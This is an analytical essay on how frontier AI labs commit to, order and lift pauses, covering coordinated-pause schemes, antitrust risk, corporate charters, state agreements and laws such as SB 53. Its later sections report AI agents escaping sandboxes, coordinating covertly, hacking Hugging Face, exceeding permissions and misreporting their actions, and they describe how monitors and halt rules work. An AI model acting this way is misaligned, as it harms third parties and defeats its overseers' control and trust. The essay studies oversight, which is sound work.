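As Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite, the company used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If it can't tell what its rivals are doing, it is therefore free to continue, whereas the old rule would have kept a pause in place, at least on paper.

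### Coordinated pausing

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause in response to a shared signal. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work when the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

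The scheme has several versions. In the loosest, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In a stricter version, each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a still stricter version, the companies sign a formal agreement.

A failed test solves the problem of who stops first, because every developer learns of it and it applies to all of them. It also gives each developer a new reason to want its rivals' models to fail and its own to pass, so the auditor must be hard to influence. The loosest version of this arrangement does little to prevent cheating. Felstead recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

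Anthropic came close to endorsing a joint pause in a report on AI self-improvement on 4 June 2026. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", which is weaker than promising to do so. Under the conditions Felstead lists, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts and ends the pause. No such system of verification existed.

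### Amodei's call to slow down

Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for less than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

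Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the possible agreements in the order of difficulty he gives them, from a ban on obviously dangerous uses, to testing before release, to a "speed limit" on self-improvement, to a full pause.

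Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow it down, and that every step that would do so depended on somebody else.

Rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. He said pacing didn't mean stopping, only going "slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. These replies gave slightly more reason to expect a joint slowdown, but none named a trigger or a date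 that anyone could check.

President Trump dismissed the warnings, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins," TheWrap reported. Several developers, including Anthropic, later signed an agreement with the White House on policing their own models.

Others objected to who would set the pace. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a few powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone could go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race when it proposed to slow it. A slowdown that kept developers in their current order would benefit the leader most, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

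Anthropic did slow down alone in November, when it postponed the first stage of training its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and held back some releases while it improved its filters against misuse. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, so the company itself judges whether it has made enough progress.

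*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading after a short delay is thin evidence, but it suggests that a brief pause can do a leading company less harm than the game's payoff of 0 implies. A long pause that let a rival overtake the company would be a harder test of this.

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and believed that companies could build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on what rivals do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If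 he wouldn't, the game above doesn't describe his position, because it assumes that both players prefer a joint pause to a race.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that agreements between competitors simply to limit output are among these. A promise by several laboratories to stop developing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

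Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risk, but a company would still face years of litigation and possible damages of three times the loss.

He finds little legal risk if each company decides alone to pause, and much more if they make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. In the game, firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a joint pause stable, but in court they are also good evidence that the competitors had an agreement.

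Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also cites experts who point to earlier official guidance that lets companies share cybersecurity information. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

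These positions conflict less than they seem to. Competitors can probably exchange warnings and test results under existing law. An agreement on when each of them will stop training is legally much riskier, and the case for a waiver is strongest for that kind of agreement.

The request was poorly received in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the administration took a similar position in October. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

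On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the public replies as acceptance, and use his remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If a court accepted that theory, a company could hardly announce that it would pause if others did, because a rival's public acceptance might complete an unlawful agreement.

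A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of this, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. It would also remove the fear of pausing alone, at least among the companies it covered. In his November essay, Amodei favours a similar approach, in which a federal centre for AI standards would decide when a pause in training is warranted. He prefers this to a cap on computing power for AI research because it would reward companies for developing better safeguards. An American statute wouldn't bind a developer in China, so he still wants an international agreement.

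## Which document holds the commitment, and who can enforce it

The United States has no law requiring every AI developer to stop at the same threshold, so a company that wants to bind itself has to choose which document will contain its promise. That choice determines who can change the wording, how much warning outsiders get, and who can go to court if the company ignores the promise.

The table ranks the main options from weakest to strongest. The rows on corporate documents follow the default rules of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated.

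| Instrument | Who can change it | Notice to outsiders | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management, sometimes with the board | None, unless a law requires it | Nobody directly | Bad publicity, or a claim that the company misled people |
| Board resolution | The board | None | The board | Overruling or dismissing executives |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board | None at a private company | Shareholders | Court order |
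| Corporate charter | Board and shareholders together | A public filing once they have agreed | Shareholders | Court order |
| Private contract | The parties | None | The other party | Damages or a court order |
| Agreement with a public authority | The company and the authority | Whatever the agreement requires | The authority | Court order |
| Statute | The legislature | Public debate | A regulator or attorney general | Fines, sometimes an order to withdraw a product |

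The ranking is rough because even a strong document can contain a weak commitment. A charter that requires directors to consider safety demands less of them than a policy that requires them to stop an AI system.

A company can also put its commitments in more than one kind of legal document, as OpenAI did when it restructured in October 2025. Until then, a nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's commercial business through a subsidiary. OpenAI turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Some of these are now in the PBC's charter and others are in contracts, and the agreements with the two states cover all of them.

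### From a policy to the charter

A published policy is the weakest form of commitment because the people it restrains can rewrite it. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the first half of 2026, and no regulator or court had to approve the changes.

A board resolution, a formal decision by the directors, takes the decision away from the executives, but the directors can reverse it with another resolution. In September 2024, OpenAI's board used a resolution to set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI hasn't published that resolution, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the committee may do.

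Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections. Shareholders can amend them, and so can the board if the charter allows it. A court might strike down a bylaw that requires a pause without exceptions. In 2008, in *CA v. AFSCME*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a proposed bylaw that would have made a board repay some shareholders' election expenses. The court objected that directors might have to pay even when their fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care they owe the company and its shareholders, required them to refuse.

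The charter is harder to change and can also limit the board's authority. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the business except where that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. OpenAI's public benefit corporation relies on this exception. On safety and security issues, its charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

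Under the usual balancing rule for a public benefit corporation (PBC), a director could defend either pausing or continuing as reasonable, but OpenAI's clause prevents a director from using revenue to justify a vote to release a dangerous model. In the inequality C ≤ H + qP, the clause removes lost profit from C, the loss from pausing.

However, the clause leaves a loophole. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI develops it first can count falling behind as harm to the mission, and may sincerely reach the same decision as a director who cares about profit.

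OpenAI's Charter, the 2018 statement of principles, is not part of the corporate charter despite its name. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the Charter's stop-and-assist clause would have to be in the corporate charter to legally bind the public benefit corporation (PBC).

### What a Delaware board can promise by contract

Section 141(a) also limits what a board can promise outside the charter. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it gave its founder, Ken Moelis, a contractual veto over 18 kinds of board decision. A pension fund that owned shares later sued. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the vetoes, finding that they covered so much that the board was no longer really running the company. The court said a company could restrict its board in this way, but only in its charter.

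The ruling alarmed companies with similar contracts, and Delaware's legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or won't take them without someone's approval. The company must get something in return, and the contract can't include anything that the charter couldn't lawfully contain. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, without deciding whether the vetoes had been valid.

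The new section 122(18) lets a company give a shareholder a veto over, for example, releasing a model that has met a trigger. OpenAI's nonprofit is a shareholder, so the section appears to support the contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee a right to approve the PBC's safety decisions. An outside auditor without shares can't rely on the section. If the company challenged the auditor's veto, a court would have to decide whether the contract was an ordinary commercial one or an attempt to run the company from outside.

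The new section doesn't remove directors' fiduciary duties either, so shareholders can still argue that the board breached them by signing away its freedom to release a product.

Few people can sue a public benefit corporation (PBC) for neglecting its public purpose. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Shareholders can sue over how the board has balanced competing interests, but only if they own at least 2% of the company between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

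At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% holding about $10 billion. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would make it far easier for investors to qualify to sue. But investors usually lose money in a pause, so they are unlikely to go to court to demand one.

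### OpenAI's agreements with two states

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a state attorney general enforces its purpose on behalf of the people it is meant to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's control over the business, which would have left the attorneys general with almost no say in how the business was run. Because the nonprofit kept control, the attorneys general can act if, for instance, its directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

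The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the most detailed terms. It requires the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) to include a duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.

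The memorandum does not mention halting training. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it may well have that power. But the phrase "up to and including" suggests that stopping a release is the most it can do, and executives who wanted to continue a training run could argue that the committee cannot stop it.

The notice terms are weaker than they first appear. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

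- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint PBC directors or materially reduces its special share rights
- moving either headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only when California has all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the attorney general hires. But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so the notice mainly gives the office time to prepare a lawsuit. The list also includes the mission, but not the separate duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. Removing that duty from the charter would break the agreement, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to give 21 days' notice first. Material changes to the committee's authority require advance notice, but of no fixed length.

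Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine or other fixed penalty, so a judge would have to choose a remedy, most likely an order to comply. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement has the weakness Schelling saw in the buyer's bet, because OpenAI would need to persuade only one elected official, now or in the future, to end it. The memorandum doesn't require that official to consult the public.

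Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, instead issued a Statement of No Objection, after hiring outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The commitments largely match California's. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, both require 21 days' notice of changes to control, the mission and the nonprofit's share rights. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

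So far the public has had little basis for judging whether OpenAI has kept these commitments. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue or published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, because of the attack on Hugging Face. Critics can only press the attorneys general to act. The Economic Security Project publicised a letter from one coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, questioning whether the company was meeting its legal duty to put its mission first.

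An agreement with a government isn't always enforceable. In the autumn of 2026, several developers signed an accord on self-policing with the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which they voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". It belongs with the published policies in the table, even though a president signed it.

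### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's safety framework legally binding but leaves most of its content to the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

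The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. It doesn't have to contain a promise to pause, but if it does, breaking that promise is illegal. It is also illegal to make a materially false or misleading statement about having kept the promise, unless the statement was made reasonably and in good faith.

A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The change can take effect before publication, so a developer could relax a threshold on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. Those reasons would have to be truthful, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve them.

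The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators cut it from $10 million before the bill passed. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes. If a pause would cost a company $100 million, a $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision, even if the company were certain to be fined. Fines for several violations would add up, but the embarrassment of losing in court probably matters more.

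New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state later amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, follow it, and proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Following the Code is a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not.

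The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act is the only one of the three laws that explicitly gives a regulator the power to stop a model.

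Legislatures can change these laws too. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws, including California's and New York's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that the proposal came in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in Congress. A federal law could extend California's approach nationwide or replace the state laws with weaker duties.

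### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. Midas claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

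OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes protections against misuse by customers, including training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The dispute was over the additional safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that a model needed these only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

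Midas answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had led the field in completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

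The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On the facts in the report, OpenAI's position is weak but perhaps not unlawful. A company has done little to bind itself if it writes an ambiguous rule, interprets it in its own favour on the day of a release and relies on indirect tests to meet it. But a court might accept that OpenAI's reading was reasonable and made in good faith, which would at least protect the company's statements about its own compliance. Clear drafting matters more once a framework has legal force, because companies can then use any ambiguity as a defence.

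### A narrower framework for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as its public summary for the EU Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

The most important omission from the new framework is the old one's instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold, even though the new highest cyber tier describes almost exactly the same abilities. Under the new framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, while a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development".

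Other promises are also weaker in the new document. OpenAI works with outsiders on testing under the Preparedness Framework, but under the new document it "may solicit and obtain" their input. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, whereas the new document covers them only in some cases. However, the new document adds manipulation of the public as a category of risk, though OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory.

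OpenAI explains the split by saying that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The distinction is fair, but it leaves OpenAI's strictest promise outside the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model, California would struggle to show that the company had violated that document.

SB 53 gives every developer a reason to make this split, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict pause in its legal framework and risks less by promising little there. A legislature could remove the incentive by requiring every framework to include a halt, with a trigger and a condition for resuming. It could also treat all of a company's published safety policies as part of its framework, though companies might then publish less.

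OpenAI's process for changing the new framework is also fairly loose. Its legal department oversees updates. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and the document does not require the committee's approval. The committee's contract might give it the right to approve them, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### Courts and broader laws

Promises outside the legal framework can still matter in court. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Older consumer protection laws are broader, and California has used one of them.

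On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI nonprofit and its public benefit corporation over the attack on Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state's legal theory succeeds, a company could face legal consequences for ignoring a policy that no statute required it to write.

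The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct alleged in the suit. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the safeguards and technical reports it has produced since. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened an investigation and issued a subpoena in September. Bonta says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions.

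Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. If a judge granted it, the court would be imposing a halt that OpenAI had never promised.

Courts are slow compared with AI development, though. California filed its suit about four months after the attack. OpenAI paused and restarted its largest training run in less than half that time.

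## How a pause is ordered, carried out and lifted

Courts take months to act, so the people who stop an AI system in time nearly always work for the company that built it. An employee or a monitoring tool raises the alarm. Staff on duty may have to halt work before they know the facts. A more senior body then decides whether the halt should continue, and someone later allows the work to resume. OpenAI went through this process several times in 2026. It has published dates for most of the decisions but has seldom said who made them.

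### Who can order a halt

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees who lead safety work, only makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members at the nonprofit, can halt a release even if management objects.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety committee has four members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024.

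Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but wouldn't say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He gave more detail on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said it had met no pushback.

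This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, though Kolter's quoted remarks don't identify the models, the length of the delays or what had to change. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. His examples also concern releases, whereas the worst failure of 2026 happened during an internal test. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Even if someone had, a committee of part-time directors would struggle to stop a test at short notice.

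Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to one person. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions about training and release, received reports that the company was breaking the policy, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. Version 3.0 keeps the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who later defended dropping the promise to pause.

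Naming an officer makes clear who is answerable. But a co-founder has a great deal to lose from a long pause, and since February 2026 the policy has required a pause only in the narrow circumstances described earlier. Anthropic has paused work without being required to. In August 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*OpenAI ən güclü süni intellekt modellərinin təlimini müvəqqəti dayandırıb*, 2026), Anthropic said it had paused some cybersecurity tests and some high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions. The company resumed most of the training after strengthening its monitoring and better isolating the test systems.

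### Three alerts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI received three alerts before it told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. All three came at a weekend, when few senior people are likely to be at work.

After the first, on Saturday 27 June, on-call staff let a cybersecurity test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents in the test that were using an improvised message board. They had identified the right test and much of the problem. In their defence, agents in a test of hacking ability are supposed to behave like hackers, so strange activity was less alarming there than elsewhere.

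The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says responders found evidence that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and made repairs over two days. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

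The decision to resume was therefore based on repairs to one service. Nobody had to show that agents which had got past one barrier would not try to get past the next. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, a day after the restart, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI's third alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, 5 a.m. in California. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, and had fully blocked new runs by the next day. On 20 July they connected the activity with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and promised a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI (2026) mentions no earlier involvement by the committee.

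OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It promises a new procedure that will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part, and will "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending an activity and approving its return. OpenAI published that promise on 26 August, two months after the first alert, so the staff on call in June probably had no clear rule about who could stop the test.

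### The 30-minute rule

After the breach, OpenAI adopted the rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary is false. On 18 August, OpenAI explained how such alarms reach staff.

Detectors first inspect a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text. If they flag a concern, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the concern. The safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone follows the rule.

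On 19 July the same deadline would have required a halt by 12:33 UTC, five hours before responders began stopping the runs. The rule might also have prevented the breach, because the June alert reflected real activity and nobody could have dismissed it as false. But that alert came from a different tool and concerned suspicious network activity, which might not have counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary.

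The rule requires so little evidence for a halt because a short pause does far less harm than letting a real breach continue. Suppose a day's pause does 1 unit of harm and letting a real breach continue does 200. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, carrying on does 200p units of expected harm, so pausing is better whenever p exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%. A team that waits until it thinks a breach is more likely than not is using a threshold a hundred times too high. These numbers are invented, but the threshold is low whenever a breach would do far more harm than a short pause.

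The rule works only where the monitors are running, and OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning didn't cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. They now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra that involves tools. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which Fortune (2026) notes is not always an accurate guide to its aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning.

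OpenAI's description also does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between the three teams. A research team may think the alarm is false while the security team is unsure. The word "conclusively" favours the security team, but the rule would be stronger if any one team could order the halt and only a separate official could lift it.

### How OpenAI carried out its halts

OpenAI paused only some of its work after the breach. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item, letting some of it resume and sending some back for changes. Reinforcement learning on models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

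The finding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability led to further restrictions that delayed its development and release. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted on 28 August, while OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune reported that the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

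On 20 September a model in training again reached the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions. The company announced the decision on 28 September, shortly before its annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Because the timing was awkward, the decision is better evidence of restraint than a delay nobody would have noticed.

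| What OpenAI halted | When | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model | Before July 2026 | Better results when staff replayed past failures |
| Cyber evaluations | Until 7 July | Repairs to the compromised service |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks after the breach | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Largest training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
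| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs and staged attacks on its own systems |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | None, as OpenAI dropped the release |

### What it took to restart

OpenAI judged the evidence for every restart in the table. Its most detailed account of such a decision is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which discusses the long-running model that had circumvented restrictions during internal use. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that could interrupt it. Staff then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI restored limited access.

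Testing a repair against the failures that prompted it is sensible, but the model doesn't behave identically each time, so a replay without misbehaviour may just be luck. OpenAI also judged the remaining failures itself and classed them all as low-severity, including one in which the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. An outside reviewer might have agreed, but the team that wanted the model back shouldn't be the only one to judge how serious its failures are.

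Before restarting the largest training run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs and tests. It didn't publish what results would be good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. OpenAI restarted the run before publishing a new version.

The September incident came 23 days after that restart. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI wrote in a passage quoted by *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The new security requirements had therefore left a gap in one of the controls they were meant to strengthen. July's restart had failed in much the same way after one day. Both times, a model found a weakness that remained after OpenAI had repaired the ones it knew about.

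OpenAI improved its procedure for the September pause by announcing in advance two conditions for resuming training. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, and then do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Teams of AI agents acted as the attackers, and they escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet, which led to software patches and tighter network limits. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

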